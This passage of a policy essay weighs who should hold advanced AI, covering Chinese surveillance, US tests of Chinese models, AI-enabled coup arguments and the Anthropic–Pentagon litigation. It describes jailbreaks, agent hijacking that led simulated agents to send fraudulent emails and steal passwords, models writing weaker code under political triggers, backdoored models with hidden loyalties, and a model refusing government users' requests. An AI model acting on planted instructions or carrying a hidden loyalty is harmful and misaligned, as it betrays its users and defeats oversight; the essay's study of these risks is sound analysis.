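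That second reply is morally sound, but it gives little support to the claim that democracies need a lead, because an American lead may not protect people in China. As a rough calculation, suppose that 1.4 billion people each send 50 messages a day, and that each message is about 30 *tokens*, the pieces of words that language models process. The total is 2.1 trillion tokens a day. A small model made of eight billion numbers performs about 16 billion calculations per token, and an H100 chip can in practice do around 400 trillion calculations a second. About 1,000 H100s could therefore process all the messages, and the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 of them.

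A small model would make many mistakes, and analysing speech and video would take far more chips than analysing text. Still, a government can read its citizens' messages with models years out of date. A longer American lead would therefore protect Chinese citizens less than it would protect foreign governments and companies, whose security depends on how their tools compare with China's.

### Courts, elections and the press

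No Chinese court has the independence to stop a surveillance programme that the Party leadership wants, and no newspaper could campaign against one for long. Courts do sometimes limit surveillance by businesses. In 2019 a law professor named Guo Bing sued a safari park in Hangzhou that had started to require face scans from its season-ticket holders, and judges eventually ordered the park to delete his data.

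Chinese companies have little room to refuse government demands. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An American company, by contrast, can fight a government demand in court and say so publicly.

The Chinese government responds to some pressure. In November 2022 people in many cities protested against its Covid restrictions, and it abandoned most of them within weeks, though the restrictions were also failing and hurting the economy. Police reportedly used phone data and facial recognition to trace some protesters. If better AI let the police find organisers before a protest began, it would weaken one of the few remaining checks on the government.

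This premise distinguishes China from the United States more than the others do. It is about what could stop a government, so it still applies when two governments have bought the same software and hacked each other's networks.

### Tests of Chinese models' safeguards

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. With a common *jailbreak* (a prompt that tricks a model into answering requests it would normally refuse), DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

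CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

CAISI was not neutral. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and part of its job is to strengthen American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" that showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation a political hit piece. He makes uncensored models, so he has little sympathy for safeguards in general. He objects that outsiders cannot check CAISI's private benchmarks,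 and he argues that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with other open-weight models, which tend to have fewer safeguards wherever they come from. CAISI did include one, gpt-oss, but one model isn't enough to tell whether DeepSeek's results come from its being Chinese or its being open-weight. Hartford is also right that the evaluation reported no evidence of hidden spying functions in DeepSeek's weights.

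A gap between 94% and 8% is too large for a slanted choice of questions to explain, but it describes models from 2025. In July 2026, CAISI published mixed results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack and had no openly criminal purpose, and Kimi K3 was similarly compliant. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

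In the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI left on the American companies' *system-level safeguards*, which are separate filters that run on a developer's servers and check what goes in and out of the model. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without these filters. The comparison fairly shows what a user gets from each, but it doesn't show how carefully Z.ai trained its model or what protections Z.ai's own service has.

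Refusal training does less to stop someone determined to do harm, who can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, Chinese or American. Much of the difference in risk between Chinese and American models therefore comes from the decision to publish weights, and the Chinese developers now closing their models could reverse that decision.

Weak safeguards are also a different kind of danger from a powerful Chinese state. They help criminals and terrorists everywhere, including in China. A Chinese ministry would not need weak safeguards, because it could use a version of the model with the safeguards removed, even if the public version was strict.

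Refusals are only part of safety. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. This is probably the best evidence for the premise, though a company may run tests that it doesn't publish. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, warns against the further assumption that China doesn't care about AI safety. The presenter had heard American developers take this for granted in policy discussions. Anthropic itself acknowledges that a growing number of Chinese researchers are concerned about safety.

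### Code for Tibetans, Uyghurs and American officials

A Chinese model might also treat people differently according to Beijing's politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of this by CrowdStrike, an American security company. Its researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, adding a few irrelevant words about the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They tried 121 versions of these words five times with each task, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model then rated the security of the code. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human reviewer 91% of the time about which code was vulnerable.

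When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or eight percentage points. CrowdStrike tested so many versions of the prompt that a few would look bad by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain, though, why the bad results involved Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or filters, so the refusals came from the weights.

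CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write bad code for these groups. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to do this may have given it negative associations with certain names, which then affected unrelated work. If so, the flaw is an accident that Chinese censorship made more likely.

Booz Allen, a large American government contractor, followed this up in 2026 by testing four newer Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. The technical appendix to its *What's in America's Code?* reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. The increases were 130%, 20% and 5%, so this finding rests mostly on one model. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, showed no increase, and neither did Claude. Because the models refused so often, Booz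 Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. The appendix also says that the Chinese models refused every task aimed at China while accepting the same task aimed at Russia, but its chart shows average refusal rates of 80% or less. The models still seem likely to refuse tasks aimed at China more often.

A Chinese model's answers can also depend on who hosts it and what language it is used in. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on sensitive American subjects. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic.

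Private owners can build in biases too. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, compares CrowdStrike's findings with the chatbot Grok's bias towards its owner, Elon Musk. In 2025 users noticed that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. But an American developer can choose to build a model that criticises the American president, while Chinese law requires every public chatbot in China to stay within the Party's limits.

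### Who would set the rules

Anthropic argues that whichever political system produces the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone. Some Chinese writers hope for similar influence. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor in Beijing, urges the Chinese government to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. This is his advice, not government policy. His plan doesn't depend on having the best model. He expects cheap, open models to win over developing countries first, an approach he compares to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside.

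A lead in AI is therefore less closely connected to influence over the rules than the premise suggests. The European Union has written the most detailed AI law of any major power, though it has no leading developer. But a government with power over the leading developers can impose decisions on other countries directly, as Washington did with the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A Chinese government with that power could presumably do the same, with no independent court to hear an appeal.

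Anthropic recommends an American version of Di's plan, in which the US government would promote American chips and models abroad, partly to keep Chinese companies from establishing themselves there. Other countries would rely on a foreign power under either plan, and their choice would depend mostly on which government they trust more.

### The security dilemma

Other critics accept much of the evidence about China but argue that acting on it would make matters worse. Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make a rival less safe, the rival responds in kind, and both end up in more danger. The American international relations theorist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. A model that can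 find flaws in a country's own power grid can also find them in a rival's, and nobody can tell by looking at the chips whether they will be used for defense or attack.

China has some reason to fear an American lead. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and thinks a democratic coalition that was predominant in AI could contain autocracies. He considers these aims defensive, but a Chinese leader is unlikely to agree. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If Chinese leaders expected to fall behind for good, they might abandon safety testing, attack data centres, or move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

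Supporters of an American lead reply that American policy did not start the race. Anthropic notes that China set up its national chip fund and its Made in China 2025 programme years before the United States restricted chip sales. Supporters can also quote Jervis, who recognised that restraint may encourage a state that wants to expand. The objection is therefore strong if Chinese leaders mainly want security and much weaker if they want dominance. They may want both, and outsiders cannot reliably tell how much they want each.

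Anthropic also expects China to cooperate more readily on safety if the United States is far ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. These positions are compatible if the United States is willing to bargain with its lead. China has little reason to sign an agreement if the United States means to keep that lead forever.

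### How far ahead is far enough

In his September 2026 proposal to slow down AI development, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. He concludes that democracies should make their lead as large as possible. Qian replies that no lead will ever feel large enough.

Qian argues that people who worry about China judge the race by some Chinese strength other than the quality of its models, and assume that this strength will soon turn into a lead. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the chips China lacks. Several well-known researchers have moved back to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies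 pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. China is also said to have more data, but only about 1.1% of the web is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train on much the same material.

There will always be another strength of this kind to worry about, so those who promise to slow down after getting further ahead may never do it. President Trump's reaction to Amodei's proposal fits Qian's account. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

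Developers can still reasonably want a margin for error, because nobody can measure the lead exactly and a secret Chinese project might be more advanced than the public models. But they can estimate how large that margin should be. If they needed six months for extra safety work and estimates of the lead could be four months too high, they would need a measured lead of about ten months before slowing down. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would be enough on those figures. However, Anthropic doesn't say in its paper that developers should slow down once they reach the target, and in its favourable scenario the lead is still growing.

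ChinaTalk's comparison with cycling is another reason to think a smaller lead might be enough. If American companies improved their models more slowly or released them later, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government rejects this argument. Asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. When American security agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation that month, the commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique and that the United States was seeking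 a monopoly.

After Vice President JD Vance warned other countries in February 2025 against working with authoritarian regimes on AI, China's foreign ministry said it opposed drawing lines by ideology and stretching the concept of national security, as Trend reported in *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China had already said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed using a technological monopoly to hold others back. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI and called for a governance framework among developing countries.

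The description of American policy as containment is largely accurate. Anthropic openly hopes to "lock in" a lead over China, which amounts to containment. But containing a government may be justified if it is dangerous enough, and the Chinese reply omits Xinjiang and the lack of independent courts. The principle of equal access to technology also serves China's interests, since China is in second place. China's position is more persuasive to developing countries, many of which resent depending on American permission and have no quarrel with Beijing.

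### If a democracy lost its checks

Amodei writes that he singles out China because of its combination of AI, autocracy and surveillance, not out of animus. Anthropic likewise says that its concern is with any powerful authoritarian system that has frontier AI. The argument is therefore about a type of government, and would apply to any country that came to have one. (Burgum's remark about the arms race is different, because it would apply to a democratic rival but never to the United States.)

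Elected leaders in Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary weakened their countries' courts and independent press over several years while continuing to hold elections. None of those countries had a frontier AI developer. If the same thing happened in the United States, its government would be closer to the frontier than China's. It would also have far more compute than China's, and its intelligence agencies already hack foreign networks. Developers' safeguards would offer little protection if the government could order companies to remove them and no court would intervene. By Amodei's criteria, such a government would rank above the Chinese Communist Party as a danger, and it would inherit whatever lead American companies had.

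## Democratic governments and AI companies as holders

An elected leader who wants to escape the control of parliament and the courts needs many people's help. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Although the soldiers had the means to stop them, enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited this partly to the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders. If machines had replaced the soldiers, the outcome might have depended on whose orders the machines followed.

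### How a few people could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. The argument concerns AI that outdoes the best human experts at skills such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. It has four premises:

1. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people.
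2. AI that can do those people's work makes their cooperation unnecessary.
3. Whoever builds or commands the AI can make it loyal to one person, openly or in secret.
4. A few people may have the most capable AI to themselves for a while.

The history of coups supports the first premise. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview, begins with how people stage coups without AI. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. That is why plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Each recruit is also a possible informer. If everyone in a plot has a 2% chance of giving it away, a plot of 50 people has a 36% chance of staying secret, compared with 90% for a plot of five.

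AI would not have to replace a whole army to change this. Davidson and his co-authors note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene. The second premise covers Amodei's worry about drone armies with too few "fingers on the button", as well as the officials, analysts and engineers a new regime would need afterwards.

A president could openly order military AI to obey him alone. Officers, judges and voters would know about the order and could resist it while they still had some power. They would have no such warning if a developer gave a model a secret loyalty, training it to behave normally in every test and later serve a particular person or group. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on without anyone else finding out.

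Experiments have shown only that a developer can hide simple behavior in a model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. But reacting to a date is much easier than serving someone's interests through months of unforeseen events, and nobody has shown that a developer could hide that kind of loyalty.

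The fourth premise already holds in a mild form. For example, only Anthropic and its selected partners could use Claude Mythos Preview. If access to a far more powerful model were restricted in the same way, opposition politicians, judges and journalists would have no comparable tool to detect or counter what its users were doing.

### Remedies and objections

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, monitor how their own executives use the models, audit the models for secret loyalties and share the most advanced capabilities with several parties. They also want governments to adopt rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Such rules are easier to agree on early, while nobody knows who would gain from breaking them.

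Auditing may work if the auditors get enough access. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A government with only API access to a model would be in the fourth team's position.

An army under pressure from a rival might automate for ordinary military reasons and build its systems to follow the existing chain of command, which in the United States ends with the president. The objection that no army would hand its weapons to machines loyal to one man may therefore hold only when the loyalty is obvious. American officers swear their oath to the Constitution, and the designers of a combat system would have to decide what corresponds to that oath in software.

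A requirement that the systems obey the law would be hard to apply during a coup, because plotters usually claim to be acting legally. Yoon said he was using his constitutional powers. A machine in the Korean parliament would have had to decide within an hour whether he was right, a question that took the Constitutional Court four months.

Sharing advanced capabilities more widely reduces the danger of one holder becoming too powerful, but it also adds holders, some of whom may be careless or malicious. Sharing makes most sense for capabilities that a legislature, a court or a rival company could use to check other holders, and least for those that help to make a pathogen.

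A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong expects that an attempted coup would make it very easy for disloyal AI systems to seize power for themselves. Systems that took over a country on someone's orders and handed that person power would at least have done what they were told. But the plotter would have few people left to check the systems and would have to trust them. If the reader is right, even a ruthless leader has a selfish reason not to attempt a coup, though leaders have wrongly trusted subordinates before.

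### Two limits in a $200 million agreement

In 2026 an American AI company refused to let the US government use its model for two purposes, and the government punished it. The dispute tested whether a supplier in a democracy can refuse its government and whether refusing protects anyone, though nobody was attempting a coup.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received similar awards. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

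Anthropic gave a different reason for each of the two limits, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. As models improve, the objection based on unreliability gets weaker, but the objection to surveillance gets stronger because better models make mass surveillance more effective.

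Anthropic used both kinds of argument. Amodei told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. According to the court's March ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic said Claude was not ready to be used safely in either role.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited, and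 that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal.

If so, the restrictions would have hindered the Pentagon little. The Pentagon said it fought them so hard because a supplier should have no say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to telephone for permission to make an exception. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, says that media reports Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use. But an officer who depends on a system in combat might reasonably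 dislike having to wonder whether its supplier will object.

Anthropic said it needed to prohibit mass surveillance, despite existing laws against it, because much of what people would call mass surveillance is legal in America, such as an agency buying location records from a data broker.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous for the government to use and that the government needed it.

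Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for this. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and his department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

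The government did not consistently act as if it feared Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how to use Claude Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports.

xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. OpenAI's contract allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes but cited existing law and Pentagon policy, including the rules on human control of weapons. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased data. It planned to run the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safeguards. Amodei called the safeguards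 "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

OpenAI thus obtained on paper some of what Anthropic had been refused, but how durable those limits are depends on their wording. The Pentagon can change a limit that follows its own policy on autonomous weapons by revising the policy, but it needs OpenAI's agreement to change a fixed prohibition in the contract.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, then upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

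Both rulings can stand because the laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
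| Court | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
| Designation | struck down | upheld |
| Government's reason, as the court saw it | retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice before the designation | required | not required, because of the urgency |

Lin found that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage and so did not apply to a company that openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had dropped its main technical argument. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to use it. The government's remaining reason was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the First Amendment, but she did not order the Pentagon to buy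 anything.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, interpreted "manipulate" in Section 4713 to include controlling how a product works, even openly and honestly. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. Katsas accepted that Anthropic does this "with noble intentions", but he thought the law applied regardless of a supplier's motive. He also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would enforce its contract terms through training, so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

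This is compatible with Lin's technical findings, since a company that cannot alter an installed model can still train the next one differently. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that Anthropic had since resolved these refusals.

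Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only acts similar to the hostile acts listed before it. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly says she thought Anthropic fit the definition.) National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the majority's reading might let the government designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

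The ruling also complicates one remedy for AI-enabled coups. A developer that trained its models to refuse to help a president seize power would be manipulating them, as the majority defines it. The secretary of defence would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but he would be judging a safeguard against his own government.

The courts' explanations of the government's motive are harder to reconcile than their readings of the two laws. The courts were judging different measures, and Lin's case included the president's order and the attempted boycott, but Hegseth made both formal designations at the same time and in the same dispute. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports the majority's view that Anthropic's contract position, not its speech, led to the designation. The majority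 noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy on AI safety and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that the continued negotiations suggested the private disagreement had not been serious enough to explain the punishment.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but contractors may use Claude for unrelated business. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged it on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, based on three major cases since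 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive branch. The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The dispute offers mixed evidence on whether democratic safeguards work. Anthropic publicly refused its government, sued it and got a court order against it in 17 days, which is hard to imagine in China. But Anthropic could afford a long fight. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. A small supplier might have given in by the deadline.

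### Who should decide what is allowed

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. A company also sees only part of a military situation. People who like Anthropic's limits may not like the next supplier's. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea, and many people thought the decision should not have been his.

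Anthropic's warnings about AI can be used against it. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank allied with Trump cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier models when it opposed a rehearing. If AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, it is odd for a democracy to let a private company set the limits on it.

The best counterargument is that "lawful" often means whatever the government's own lawyers have approved in secret. For years, the National Security Agency collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls with the approval of a secret court. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. Until that ruling, an "all lawful uses" clause would have let the agency use an AI company's model to analyse those records.

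The kind of power a supplier has also matters. Musk could leave Ukrainian forces without a connection in the middle of a war. Anthropic stated its limits in advance, could not shut down an installed model, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Refusing to sell on those terms is not much of a veto when the customer has alternatives. The government's argument is therefore a convincing reason to choose a different supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to forbid every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

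A company's refusal also achieves less when the government can turn to other suppliers. If four companies could do a job and each independently had an even chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is only one in 16. Buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend, makes it harder for one company to control an army through its software, but it also makes it easier for a government to get around a company's refusal. Since Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses an installed model, it might never learn that someone had broken its terms. A law could bind both the government and every supplier, but a court would still need some way to find out about violations.

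Critics of Anthropic also point out that its limit on surveillance protects only Americans, about 4% of the world's population. If mass surveillance violates a fundamental right, it is hard to see why only Americans should have that right. A better defence of the distinction is that files on American opponents can help a president stay in power in a way that files on Brazilians cannot. This justifies the limit as a protection for American democracy but leaves Brazilians unprotected. The distinction is also difficult to maintain, because an agency that collects foreigners' messages will also collect Americans' replies.

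### Companies as holders

Once the Pentagon installs a version of Claude, it is in most respects that version's holder. Anthropic still decides what the next version will be like and controls the models on its own servers. An AI company's leaders are also in the best position to build a secret loyalty into a model, and they can use a new model before anyone outside the company knows what it can do.

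Some companies have unusual structures intended to restrain them. At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no shares can choose most of the board. OpenAI's non-profit board could dismiss its chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

That episode may have been a failure of formal oversight, but it also showed how much the developer depended on its staff. In another case, employees might use the same threat to stop a chief executive from doing something dangerous. The threat weakens as AI takes over more of their work.

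A single person inside a company can sometimes change what a model tells the public. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said someone had bypassed its review process and altered Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed within hours because the answers were absurd. A slight bias in Grok's answers about an election would have been much harder to notice.

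## Export controls: restricting goods, countries, users or uses

Governments have so far tried to influence who holds advanced AI mainly through export law. An export control can depend on the item, the destination, the end user or the end use, and the choice reflects a belief about the source of the danger. For example, a government could require a licence for every foreign sale of a facial recognition camera system, which makes sense if the system is dangerous almost anywhere. It could instead require one only for sales to certain countries or to a particular police force. It could also require one only when the buyer means to track dissidents, so that a buyer who wants to find missing children would not need one.

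All four grounds have weaknesses. An item rule needs a technical threshold, and manufacturers soon design products that fall just below it. A destination rule is easy to enforce at a port, but a buyer in a permitted country can send the goods on. An end-user rule fails if the seller doesn't know who owns the buyer. An end-use rule comes closest to targeting what people fear, but it is the hardest to check, because a buyer can put an installed camera to a new use without moving it.

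Even under the strictest export control, the exporting country's own government, companies and citizens can keep using the item. Export law therefore suits people who fear particular foreign governments, but it is incomplete for people who think a technology is dangerous no matter who controls it.

### CoCom, Wassenaar and the European rule

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which eventually had 17 members. It aimed to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and China. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell them anything on the common lists. Companies still cheated. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which American officials later blamed for quieter Soviet submarines.

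CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with Russia among its founders, and its founding document states that it is not directed against any state or group of states. The 42 members agree on lists of weapons and of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government decides which sales to license, and no member can veto another's decision. When the members stopped targeting a common enemy, they also gave up most of their power to stop one another's sales. They amend the lists by consensus, so Russia can block additions aimed at it.

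In 2021, the European Union added a rule covering exports of cyber-surveillance products that are not on any control list. A decade earlier, journalists had found that European companies had sold interception equipment to governments such as Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that the product may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that finds such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether it needs a licence.

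The European test applies to democracies as well as dictatorships, so it avoids the double standard that Gusterson criticised in the debate over nuclear weapons. But officials can't observe a future use and have to infer it largely from what the buyer has done before, so in judging the use they also judge the buyer. The rule also covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance. A system for intercepting phone calls could qualify, but a general-purpose language model that reads the transcripts probably would not. European police can buy either one without an export licence.

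### American rules from 2022 to 2025

The modern American controls on AI began with a rule issued on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, administers most American export controls. The rule restricted exports of these items to China and added limits on two end uses, supercomputers and advanced chip production. A Chinese hospital that wanted the best chips faced the same restriction as a weapons laboratory. American officials defended this by citing China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the army.

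Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, which it could legally sell to China. DeepSeek used H800s for the models that startled American investors in January 2025, although the bureau had closed this gap in October 2023 with new rules, which it said would reinforce the 2022 controls on China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. The new rules also restricted sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were delivered, so a control on a country became partly a control on end users.

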